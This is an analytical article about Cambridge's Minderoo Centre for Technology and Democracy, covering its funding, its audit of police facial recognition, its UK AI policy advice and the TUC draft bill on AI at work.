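# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and AI ethics research at Cambridge

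## Origins, funding and aims of the centre, 2013 to 2021

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It studies how digital technology, and the companies that build it, affect democracy, work and the environment, and it offers its research to lawmakers and regulators. Gina Neff, a sociologist, has directed it since 2021. It is named after the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy that provided its founding money. In July 2026 the centre moved to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), which announced in *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) that the foundation was giving a new £3 million over three years. As of December 2026, CISL still hosts the centre.

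### Two projects at CRASSH

The centre's first host was CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which opened in 2001 to bring together scholars from different faculties. In 2013 CRASSH began a five-year project called Conspiracy and Democracy, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. John Naughton directed it with the historian Richard Evans and the political theorist David Runciman, according to the centre's profile *Professor John Naughton*. They set out to write a "natural history" of conspiracy theorising. *Expanding the Conversation*, a fundraising brochure for CRASSH's twentieth anniversary, gives the project's main result as the finding that conspiracy theories had become mainstream beliefs across much of Europe and the United States. It also describes the new centre as building on this work.

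Naughton and Runciman ran a second, shorter project, Technology and Democracy, from 2014 to 2016. CRASSH's *Technology and Democracy* page lists two research fellows, Daniel Wilson and Nora Ni Loideain, and places the project within a larger CRASSH programme on digital knowledge. Judging by its subject, this project looks like a closer predecessor of the centre than the conspiracy project, although the brochure mentions only the latter.

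The continuity comes more from people than from findings. Naughton co-founded the centre and chairs its advisory board. He trained as a systems engineer, became Professor of the Public Understanding of Technology at the Open University, and writes *The Observer*'s technology column. Runciman, a Cambridge professor of politics and the author of *How Democracy Ends*, was an early board member; the centre's *David Runciman* page now lists him as a former member.

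### The foundation and its network

Andrew and Nicola Forrest set up the foundation about twenty years before the centre's launch. Andrew Forrest chaired Fortescue Metals Group, an iron-ore miner, and Fortescue dividends help pay for the foundation's work. In the Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2020), the couple put their total giving at more than AU$2 billion, including AU$520 million that year. Technology was a new and fairly small interest compared with bushfire recovery, ocean conservation and modern slavery. The foundation's Frontier Technology initiative spent about AU$205,000 in the year to June 2019 and AU$7.6 million the following year, which was under 9% of all spending on projects and partnerships.

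The initiative's main creation was the Tech Impact Network, which had three programmes. "Tackling lawlessness", the only one with a measurable aim, sought to increase the number of jurisdictions with laws that govern large technology companies effectively. "Empowering workers" offered expertise to existing labour organisations. "Reimagining tech" used art and communications to change how the public pictured the future. The universities were to gather evidence of rights violations and work out remedies, while the foundation planned to become a "unit of advocacy excellence" that would promote the results.

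Julia Powles, a legal scholar at the University of Western Australia, designed the network. Powles's laboratory in Perth was to coordinate it and to lead on lawlessness, as the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* explained. Five universities took part:

| University | Programme | Sum given at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | None |
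| Western Australia | Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab | AU$4.8 million |
| California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power | US$2.9 million |
| New York University | Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society | None |
| Oxford | Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance | None |

The UCLA figure comes from the UCLA centre that received the award, and MyNewsLA, a local news site, reported the same sum. *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, from the South African outlet Social TV, puts the whole network's initial grants at AU$20 million, or about US$14 million. This total is less well supported than the two university sums because it comes from that outlet's coverage of the launch.

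None of the launch announcements gives the size of the first Cambridge gift, but the other figures set a rough ceiling. At the exchange rate implied in the Social TV report, UCLA's award was worth about AU$4.1 million. If the total covers all five grants, that leaves some AU$11 million for Cambridge, New York and Oxford together.

### Five emphases, then four themes

The centre existed for about a year before its formal launch. In August 2020 CRASSH (2020) already described it as the first node of a planned international network. An early University of Cambridge page called it a five-year programme on what digital technologies mean for constitutional democracy, and listed five emphases:

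- countering public ignorance about technology, partly by training journalists together with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and *The Economist*
- the future of work
- the environmental impact of digital technology
- trust and accountability in the technology industry
- creative uses of technology to revive democracy in Europe

When the centre formally launched in September 2021, it had four themes: public understanding, work, environment and trust. The European strand was no longer a separate theme. The title of the trust theme had previously included accountability in the industry, but the centre's *Annual report 2021-2022* describes the theme as the relationship between digital technologies and trust within society, and includes accountability in the general mission instead.

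The centre's early work was most distinctive on the environment. In autumn 2021 Naughton led a team that made a short animated film about the "embodied" emissions of smartphones, which arise before a phone is first switched on. The film placed responsibility for improvement on manufacturers rather than customers. A workshop on the "cost of convenience" drew more than 35 participants and led to a booklet of twelve short essays. The centre also worked with the OECD, UNESCO and the Inter-American Development Bank on a March 2022 report about how AI affects women's jobs.

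The core team was small for this range of work. By March 2022 it had eight members, three of whom handled administration or communications.

### Neff's earlier research

Neff came from the University of Oxford, where she was Professor of Technology and Society at the Oxford Internet Institute and in the sociology department. The centre announced the appointment on 23 September 2021 in *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021).

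Neff studies how new technology and new data affect people at work. *Venture Labor* (2012) examined New York's internet start-ups of the 1990s and linked their culture of risk-taking to a broader shift of economic risk from collective institutions to individuals. *Self-Tracking* (2016), written with Dawn Nafus, looked at people who record data about their own health and habits, and at what they do with it. At Oxford, Neff also led a project comparing the adoption of AI across several industries and countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gina Neff* profile.

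Naughton and Runciman had approached technology through democracy and public debate. Neff was used to observing how organisations use systems after buying them, and this approach probably influenced the kind of evidence the centre would collect more than the founding documents did.

Neff also had a link with the foundation before moving to Cambridge. As part of the network's launch, the foundation released *AI @ Work*, a report from a team Neff led, according to the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*.

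### The diagnosis

When she was appointed, Neff said that large technology businesses had gained power at an unprecedented pace over twenty years, and called them a major threat to democracy and the planet. As of December 2026, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy still publishes a version of this criticism on its website, where it objects to the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies".

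In a report the year before, the Minderoo Foundation had described how it thought the technology industry causes harm. A few companies collect data on what people do online, use it to build machine-learning products, and sell these as a way to make better decisions. Police forces, welfare agencies, employers and banks then act on outputs that nobody can fully predict or explain, and the errors harm the people who are arrested or refused loans. Naughton, whom the report quoted, traced the problem to the companies' business model. Powles traced it to the law, arguing that no country had laws and institutions able to govern the industry. The other half of the diagnosis concerned the environmental harm from making devices and running data centres.

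In 2021 the claim that the power of a handful of technology companies damages democracy was a premise for research, not a finding. Few would dispute that these companies are very powerful, but the damage to democracy is contestable, and the predecessor projects do not establish it. CRASSH's summary of the conspiracy project, for instance, reports how widespread belief in conspiracy theories had become without attributing the spread to technology companies. The foundation's examples also blur who is at fault. When police choose to rely on software and arrest the wrong person as a result, they share the blame with the vendor.

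### Accountability in four parts

"Accountability" is the centre's usual word for the remedy, so it helps to have an exact meaning for it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), proposed one that scholars of public administration can test against cases. Bovens lists seven elements, which reduce to four parts:

1. An **actor**, which may be a person or an organisation.
2. A **forum**, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, to which the actor answers.
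3. A **duty to explain**: the actor must account for its conduct and justify it, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
4. **Consequences** that the actor may face.

Bovens counts the collapse of a public career as a consequence, as well as legal penalties. Consequences may also come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if nobody imposes them.

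*How the "Future Says_" Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Cashman, 2021), part of the network's own publicity, reported a complaint by Khadijah Abdurahman, who took part in a campaign that the foundation funded. The complaint was that New York City's welfare services used a predictive system whose workings were hidden, and that vulnerable families, including Abdurahman's, bore the effects. In this case, the actor is the city agency and the forum could be a court. The agency would have to explain to the court why it had singled out a family and answer questions about the prediction it relied on. The consequence might be an order to stop using the system.

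Publishing the code would fall short of this, because transparency alone makes no one responsible for judging. Abdurahman proposed redesigning such services with activists, technologists and legal scholars. Bovens would class that as participation, which may well produce a better system but happens beforehand and involves no judgement of past conduct.

The centre's statements of aims refer to "democratic accountability" without defining accountability or citing Bovens. In the centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), Neff writes of expanding the public's capacity to hold the technology sector to account. This usage is looser than Bovens's definition and mixes two senses that he later separated in *Two Concepts of Accountability*: accountability as a virtue, which is a standard of good conduct, and accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor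 to account.

The narrow definition is still a useful test of the centre's work, because it shows what a university group cannot do alone. Companies have no general duty to answer the centre's questions, and the centre cannot penalise them. It can pass its findings to a regulator, court or parliament that can demand answers or impose penalties. Whether its research produces accountability therefore depends heavily on what those bodies do with it.

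### One donor with its own campaigns

The foundation presented the network partly as a way to remove a conflict of interest. At the launch, Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, spoke of "a massive problem of industry capture" in work on the ethics of AI. A centre that relies on philanthropy has the advantage of not having to please the companies it studies.

But the foundation is itself in conflict with those companies. In *Frontier Technology* (2022), the Minderoo Foundation reported using shareholder activism against technology firms and helping small Australian publishers bargain collectively with Google. It also planned to campaign for the protection of whistleblowers. All of these efforts benefit from research that documents harm by large platforms, and none would benefit from research that found the harm exaggerated.

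If the money has an influence, it is probably through the choice of whom to fund. David said that the foundation wanted to support experts and activists who had been "unflinching" in their analysis of the industry, and people chosen on that basis need no instructions. The best reply is that Naughton and Runciman were running Technology and Democracy years before the foundation paid for anything at CRASSH, which makes it unlikely that the donor bought their conclusions. It is less reassuring about the questions that a like-minded group would not think to ask. At the launch, Neff described research to share "as we campaign for fundamental change globally", which did little to separate scholarship from advocacy.

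The centre's governance arrangements answer part of the concern. The advisory board for 2021–22 had nine members, including the director of CRASSH, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle and several people from journalism and film. It also included Sarah Wynn-Williams, who ran Frontier Technology at the foundation, and Powles, whose laboratory was funded by the same donor. The centre's site also lists Emma McDonald, a later foundation executive with a background in Australian media policy, as a board member. The donor was therefore represented on the board but was far from having a majority, and the board's role is only advisory.

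It is harder to establish who chooses the projects, whether the foundation sees drafts, and what it expects before it renews a grant. The governance chapter of the 2021–22 report contains only the board members' biographies. By Bovens's test, the foundation is itself a forum to which the centre is accountable, and it can impose a consequence by declining to renew its funding. This is not evidence that the foundation has ever shaped a finding. The centre calls itself independent, but outsiders would need to see the terms of the gift to check this.

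## Online safety law and the audit of police facial recognition, 2021 to 2023

The centre took its work to Parliament within weeks of its formal launch. In autumn 2021 a joint committee of MPs and peers was examining the draft Online Safety Bill, which would require social media companies and search engines to reduce certain harms to their users and allow Ofcom, the communications regulator, to fine them for failing. The committee's chair, Damian Collins MP, and its clerk, David Slater, asked the centre to co-host a workshop. Thirty-two people attended the two-hour event in October, including committee members, civil servants, Ofcom staff, company representatives, campaigners and academics.

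The workshop concentrated on safety by design, the principle that a company should build its service to prevent harm and not just remove harmful content afterwards. A law based on this principle lets Ofcom ask why a stranger was able to message a child, whereas under a law about removal it measures how quickly a platform takes down an abusive post. The centre then wrote a report on safety by design and submitted it to the committee as evidence.

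In its account of that year, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy claims that many of its recommendations went into the committee's report, including detailed definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers, and a role for marginalised groups in devising codes of conduct.

The committee's report, published on 14 December 2021, bears out the first of these and, more loosely, the second. The committee wanted ministers to replace the draft's vague category of content harmful to adults with specific risks tied to existing law. It also wanted less ministerial power over Ofcom and a mandatory code of practice on safety by design. But it had received more than 200 written submissions, and vague definitions of harm were a common complaint about the draft, so the centre can hardly claim the recommendation on harmful content as its own. Influence on the safety-by-design passages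 is more plausible, since the centre had spent two hours on the subject with members. The centre cites no passage that would let a reader trace its point about marginalised groups.

The opening section of the Online Safety Act 2023 includes making services "safe by design" among the law's aims. By then, children's charities and members of the House of Lords had also pressed for this.

### Researchers' access to platform data

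The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy also wanted researchers to have access to platforms' data. Outsiders cannot check whether a platform has become safer unless they can see what its users encounter, and the companies hold that data. According to the centre, it coordinated a letter to the Secretary of State during the bill's last stages, in which 20 academics and campaigners urged the government to back amendments guaranteeing this access.

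The centre and its co-signatories did not get the guarantee they had asked for. Under the 2023 Act, Ofcom only had to report on how researchers obtain data from platforms and what obstacles they face, which it did in July 2025. Parliament went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations compelling platforms to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Until a minister makes those regulations, the Act does not oblige companies to give researchers anything. Researchers in the European Union have a stronger position, because the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms. The centre and its co-signatories got roughly half of what they asked for, about two years late. Many other groups were asking for the same thing.

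### How the facial recognition audit works

In October 2022 the centre published an assessment of how British police use facial recognition. The software scores the similarity between a face in an image and each face on a watchlist. If a score passes a threshold set by the police, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to act. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes a camera. In retrospective facial recognition, police search with a stored image, such as a CCTV still. In "operator-initiated" facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone.

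Evani Radiya-Dixit, a computer science graduate from Stanford, did the research during a year as a visiting fellow, on a Rotary Foundation scholarship and under Neff's supervision. She produced a sociotechnical audit, which assesses the software together with the officers, rules and oversight bodies around it. She explained her method at the launch, which is transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022). She gathered standards from UK legislation, court judgments, the recommendations of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and work by academics, campaigners and police organisations. More than 30 people from these groups gave feedback. Radiya-Dixit thought existing impact assessments were often too general, dealt mostly with law, and were written for police forces, and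 she wanted a tool that people outside the police could use.

The scorecard has four parts:

- Legal compliance, with questions that come from the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act.
- Reliability, which covers accuracy, differences in accuracy between groups of people, and whether police follow robust practices when they use the software.
- Human decisions, meaning how officers review an alert, what training they have, and what happens when the police harm someone.
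- Expertise and oversight, including the roles of an independent ethics committee, civil society and the communities most affected.

An auditor can score each question, but at the launch Radiya-Dixit gave no totals and reported only whether each deployment met the minimum standards. The headline result is easy to grasp, but it doesn't show how widely failing forces can differ, because a force that misses on a few questions and one that misses on nearly all of them both "fail".

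### Three deployments

The first of the three to be judged was South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition, which ran from 2017 to 2019. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took the force to court over it and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. His case makes several of the audit's questions easier to follow.

The force had used the cameras at a peaceful protest, which bears on freedom of assembly, and its watchlist included people whom officers had arrested but no court had convicted. The judges had already found that the force violated Bridges's privacy and that its data protection impact assessment was inadequate, as Computer Weekly reported. They had also found against the force on whether it had examined the software for bias, under the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their policies could discriminate. Radiya-Dixit found no clear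 way for someone whom the police wrongly stopped to get redress. The force had not consulted the public or civil society before the trial. The minutes that Radiya-Dixit could find also showed no outside specialist in human rights or data protection on its ethics body, according to Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*, which cites the 151-page report.

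The audit's standards drew partly on court judgments, so a trial that the Court of Appeal had ruled unlawful was certain to fail. The other two deployments are therefore more informative tests.

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten live deployments between August 2016 and February 2019. In one, outside the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford on 28 June 2018, the cameras ran for six hours with a watchlist of 486 people. They produced five alerts from about 10,000 faces, according to *Face Recognition* (2024). With so few alerts, the treatment of each person matters, but the force had not recorded the ethnic or other breakdown of the people whom officers approached, searched or arrested after an alert, though it had published some demographic data. It had also evaluated the software internally for racial and gender bias but had not published the results. According to Greenberg's *UK Police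 Use of Facial Recognition Found to be ‘Unethical’*, the audit concluded that a court would probably have found these trials unlawful had anyone challenged them. That conclusion is reasonable after the Bridges judgment, though it remains a prediction.

The newest case was a phone app that South Wales Police tested from December 2021 to March 2022. Seventy officers from South Wales and neighbouring Gwent had it at the start, according to Thompson (2021), in *Two forces trial mobile app for real-time facial recognition*. They needed a reason to stop someone before taking a photograph. Police Professional's *Welsh police forces launch first facial recognition mobile app* gives 42 uses on 35 people, with only three photographs of women. That was too few to measure a difference between the sexes.

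Radiya-Dixit saw improvements on the earlier trials but found a serious problem with the database. It still contained custody photographs of people who had never been convicted and whose images the police had no right to keep. The force had also not clearly defined how serious an offence must be for a person's image to go on the watchlist. Someone arrested over a minor matter years earlier and then released could therefore appear as a match on an officer's phone.

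### From failure to a ban

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) groups the failures of police facial recognition under privacy, discrimination, accountability and oversight. The accountability and oversight failures were that there was no reliable human check of the software's output, people who were harmed had no clear remedy, and no independent committee regularly monitored its use. The researchers argued that existing law was too weak to prevent these harms and that the police forces had not met minimum standards, so they supported a ban on police use of facial recognition in publicly accessible places.

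The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A legislature could require almost everything the audit found missing: published bias tests, records of whom officers stop, qualified people on ethics bodies, a complaints procedure, and limits on watchlists. If those remedies are feasible, the failures support regulation, or a moratorium until Parliament passes a law. A permanent ban would be justified only if the technology would do too much harm even with these safeguards, and three failed trials cannot establish that.

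At the launch, Nour Haider, a legal officer at the campaign group Privacy International, came closest to supplying the premise. Haider thought the list of conditions was so long that police were very unlikely to meet them all in an open street, and would have limited the software to uses such as checking one person against one record inside a police station. Haider also compared live scanning to constant stop and search. Better software does not remove that objection, but the objection applies far less to the phone app, because the officer photographs one person who has already been stopped. The centre's case for a ban would have been clearer if it had treated live scanning and the phone app separately.

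A ban also has drawbacks, which the audit did not estimate. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes how live facial recognition in South Wales led officers to a missing 14-year-old girl at high risk of sexual exploitation. One such case does not justify scanning thousands of people, but it should be weighed when considering a ban. When an audience member asked what police might find missing from the scorecard, Radiya-Dixit accepted that policing priorities and risks to the public mattered, and hoped that police organisations would respond.

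### The replies

The Metropolitan Police told ITPro, for its article *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*, that it would have welcomed a chance to speak to the researchers and show them its latest data and legal framework. It described the 2016–2019 deployments as trials from which it had learned before launching the technology properly in January 2020. Mark Travis, an assistant chief constable at South Wales Police, also credited the court case with helping his force make its use of the technology "responsible, proportionate and fair". The force was already running experiments to test its improvements.

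Both replies have some merit. Two of the three cases were more than three years old when the centre published, and the audit gives little direct information about what the Metropolitan Police was doing in 2022. The statement also implies that the researchers had not interviewed the force about its deployments, although police organisations were among those that commented on the standards.

Because the audit relies on documents, an outside auditor cannot give a police force credit for testing its software if the force has not published the result. A force may therefore fail because its practice was unfair or only because it was undisclosed. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) treat the discovery of secrecy as part of an audit's purpose. Their paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, *A Sociotechnical Audit*, includes "how audits reveal what is not transparent" among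 its lessons for other auditors. This is mostly right for a public body like the police, who have a duty to show that they are complying with equality law. But a force's failure to publish a bias test does not show that its software was biased.

Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and a former police officer, welcomed the audit at the launch as a set of questions that could replace the feeling that a system is probably all right. He had little sympathy for companies that call their software too complicated to explain, and thought a force should not buy a product if it cannot show its community that the product is free of bias. He also wanted ethics committees to have a "so-what capability", meaning the ability to intervene or halt a deployment. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, this would add consequences to the duty to explain.

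He disagreed with the authors about the ban. He complained that police still had to answer statistics that were four or five years old, but added that removing bias from an algorithm does not stop people from using it in a biased way. He also argued that some use of facial recognition must be able to pass, or the standards would be ideals that everyone knows to be unattainable. Radiya-Dixit replied that a use might pass in principle, but doubted that current practice came close. She also thought that even a perfect score would leave some risks outside the audit, such as the export of the technology to countries with fewer safeguards. Her candid answer makes the scorecard harder to use as a path to approval.

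### Accuracy tests and the law since 2023

Six months after the audit, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the software the Metropolitan and South Wales forces were using. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the live system rarely produced false matches, and differences by race, age and sex were not statistically significant. South Wales Police, which had paused live use after the Bridges judgment, announced it would bring the cameras back (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023).

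The NPL tests addressed one of the audit's main complaints and showed that it was justified. At lower thresholds, the software performed differently across demographic groups, and the ten London trials had used a threshold of 0.55. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy pointed out in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) that the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people at this setting. An independent test before the first deployment could have caught the problem.

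A good result also holds only for the software and settings tested. Essex Police bought a system from another company, Corsight, but its equality assessment relied on tests of a different algorithm, according to Computer Weekly. Evaluators later tested the Corsight system itself. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* gives the false match rate as one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. At those rates, 57,000 passers-by would produce about ten false alerts with the longer list and about one with the shorter. The audit's objection to broad watchlists therefore concerns accuracy as well as privacy. The system recognised 94% of the Black men it should have recognised and 86% of the white men, a difference that the evaluators did not find statistically significant.

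Retrospective facial recognition is older and less visible than live cameras, which attract most of the protest, but it had a bigger bias problem on the evidence of the National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025). The report covers the software that police forces use to search the Police National Database with images of suspects. At one setting, the software's false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

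The ICO has begun its own audits of police forces, starting with South Wales and Gwent. In August 2025 it reported "a high level of assurance" about their procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. This is good evidence that South Wales Police had improved since 2019. But the ICO checked compliance with data protection law, a much narrower standard than the centre's, and it gave only informal feedback on the phone app because the pilot was at an early stage.

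The two Welsh forces have since trained more than 500 officers to use the app, according to Peters in *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app*. The problem with custody photographs continued after the trial. The biometrics commissioner's report for the year to March 2024 found that forces were still keeping and using images of people who had never been charged, and the previous commissioner had put the number held unlawfully at "probably several million", as Nation.Cymru reported. The defence that the audit examined old trials therefore does not hold for custody photographs.

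The legal basis for police facial recognition in Britain is still the one that the Court of Appeal described in 2020. The judges accepted that police may use the technology under their common law powers together with what the UK government calls "a patchwork of legislation, codes of practice and published police guidance". They objected to how South Wales Police had used it, which again favours regulation over a ban. In December 2025 ministers opened a consultation, now closed, on a dedicated legal framework, with a new body to take over oversight and possibly advise the police. Until Parliament passes such a law, forces will continue to rely on the existing rules, which the centre found inadequate in 2022.

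## Generative AI, work and UK regulation, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the centre published advice for the government on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of existing work. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and policymakers were discussing how Britain could build models to rival it. In *Generative AI*, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) recommended that Britain aim instead to lead the world in using such models. Ann Kristin Glenster advised the centre on technology law. Sam Gilbert was an affiliated researcher at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, which published the brief jointly with the centre and ai@cam, the university's AI programme.

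### Applying models instead of building them

Glenster and Gilbert thought it unrealistic for Britain to lead in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which then cost about $10,000 each. None of the three big cloud companies had a cluster of these chips in the UK, and the government's planned £900 million supercomputer would not be running until 2026. Britain also had a smaller venture capital market, worth $31 billion in 2022 against $235 billion in the United States.

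They also doubted that leadership would be profitable. Meta had just released a capable model that other businesses could use commercially, and competition might turn foundation models into a cheap commodity. Yet elsewhere in the brief they expected a few dominant providers to emerge and raise their prices. That would weaken the position of a country that only bought models and strengthen the case for some domestic capacity. The argument from lack of capital applies in both cases, and it is the better reason for their advice.

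They hoped AI would raise productivity in ordinary firms. Their best example was software, where AI tools were already helping developers write code up to 55% faster. They admitted that fifteen years of digital innovation had produced no discernible gain in measured UK productivity, and that only a minority of firms used existing digital tools well. This is why they strongly emphasised spreading skills and access.

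Most of the measures they proposed are ordinary levers of government:

- tax credits for businesses that apply generative AI, and larger tax reliefs for people who invest in start-ups
- pressure on cloud companies to build chip clusters in Britain, so that bodies like the NHS could run models without sending sensitive data abroad
- prizes for useful applications, and changes to school, university and adult courses
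- more money and expertise for the regulators that already enforce data protection, competition and product safety law, with a central AI office to coordinate them

Glenster and Gilbert thought existing powers were inadequate and wanted an AI Bill that would put an ethical framework into law and forbid high-risk uses. In March 2023 the government had set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and left each regulator to apply them. The researchers called these "so vague as to be nearly vacuous" and saw little reason for businesses to follow non-binding principles. They acknowledged that very specific rules quickly become outdated and very broad ones mean little, but their brief contains no draft clauses to show how a bill could avoid both problems.

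### General AI law in late 2026

Britain still has no general AI statute. The previous Conservative government asked regulators to devise their own measures but expected that legislation would eventually be needed, according to CMS's *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?* (2024). The basic arrangement has remained in place since Labour took office in July 2024. In September 2026, a government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

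That same week the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for comprehensive legislation with obligations in proportion to each system's risks. In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a Commons committee that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI Bill. Ministers have set no timetable for such a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

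Burnham hopes to get the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by November 2027, and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Compact would cover human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, makes clear that the main worry is that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human direction. An agreement designed for that problem would do little for people rejected by recruitment software.

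Ministers may gain some new powers sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Burnham accepts that the bill does not address the wider challenges of AI.

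The government has therefore kept its policy of relying on existing regulators, which the 2023 advice also recommended, but has not adopted the advice's new proposal, an AI Bill.

### A draft law for people at work

The centre had already joined an attempt to write such a law for one field, employment. In September 2023 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, set up a taskforce on AI at work, and in April 2024 the TUC published the resulting text, Allen and Masters (2024), *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters are employment barristers at Cloisters Chambers in London.

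The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the bill as co-produced. This is a generous description of the centre's part, since the barristers wrote the text. Neff co-chaired the advisory committee with Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and the centre ran the secretariat. The committee met three times and included unions, MPs from several parties, the industry body techUK, and the CIPD, which represents human resources professionals. Allen and Masters attribute the policy to the TUC alone, so membership of the committee did not amount to support for it.

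Most of the duties apply when an employer uses AI to make or support a "high-risk" decision, meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. The bill presumes that decisions about recruitment, pay, hours, discipline and dismissal are high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. The main provisions are these:

- **Risk assessment.** Before using the system, and at least every 12 months afterwards, the employer must describe its logic and data, assess the risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights, and plan how to remove them.
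- **Consultation.** The employer must share the assessment with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before the system makes its first high-risk decision. A parallel duty covers unions and other staff representatives.
- **Register.** Staff and jobseekers must be able to look up which systems the employer uses and for what.
- **Explanation and review.** A person whom a decision harms can ask for a written explanation and for a human to reconsider it.
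- **Emotion recognition.** Employers may not use software that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data in high-risk decisions that harm workers or applicants.
- **Dismissal.** A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision.

The bill also contains a right to ignore work messages outside agreed hours, and it would let unions obtain the data about their members that an employer feeds into AI systems.

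### A rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an office job and is rejected after software scores all the CVs and a recruiter reads only the top fifty. The bill covers this decision despite the recruiter's involvement, because it applies to decisions supported by AI as well as those made by AI.

She can look at the employer's register, which should record that the company uses screening software, what kind of data the software processes, and when the company last assessed it. She has no right to read the assessment, because the employer only has to share it with its staff. If she knows from the start that software was involved, she has until 1 June to ask for an explanation, and the employer has 28 days to provide one in writing, free of charge. She has until 1 September to ask for reconsideration by a person with suitable training and the power to change the result. She should ask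 for the explanation first, because an employer who has already reconsidered a decision no longer has to explain it.

If the company ignores her, she can complain to an employment tribunal within six months, and the company must prove that it complied. The tribunal can award compensation, including for hurt feelings, and recommend changes to the company's practice, but it cannot order the company to hire her. This process fully meets Bovens's definition of accountability, with the tribunal as the forum.

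Her position changes most if she suspects discrimination, for example because the software marked down gaps in employment, which are more common among women. At present a claimant must first produce facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, which is difficult for someone who cannot see the software. Under the bill the employer loses unless it shows that no discrimination took place. Its only other defence is to show that it did not build or modify the system, that it audited every stage of the system's development for discrimination before use, and that it had safeguards in place afterwards.

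The draft does not require employers to tell each rejected applicant that software played a part, so she may never think to check the register. An employer can also refuse an explanation if providing one is not "reasonably practicable", and the clause on human reconsideration contains the same exception. Read literally, that clause would exempt a company from having a person reconsider the case if its software is too opaque to explain. This looks like a drafting error, but it would remove the protection where applicants most need it.

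### Objections, and what became of the bill

In 2024 the government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who could tailor rules to each industry. Employers using recruitment software already had to comply with equality and data protection law. One objection is that people's rights under these laws are hard to use when they cannot find out what the software did. The human rights committee's 2026 report lists opacity and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections.

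The audit would be difficult for employers. It must start with the collection of training data, but a retailer that buys screening software cannot inspect how the supplier collected it. The centre's own 2023 brief quotes a parliamentary group on how hard it is to test other companies' systems for bias. Allen and Masters partly anticipated this. A tribunal would have to take account of certification by an approved body, so one certificate could help many buyers, and customers who needed the defence would press suppliers to open their systems to auditors. Ministers could also exempt businesses with fewer than ten employees from many of the duties. A firm of thirty people would still have to carry out annual assessments and consultations, which is a real burden if it only wants to sort CVs.

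In a joint statement carried by Computer Weekly, Allen and Masters argued that others had called for control of AI at work but nobody had done "the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation". The claim is fair, and producing that draft is the bill's main achievement. The TUC (2024) also cited a YouGov poll in which 69% of working adults agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. The poll is good evidence of support for consultation, but not of support for the reversed burden of proof.

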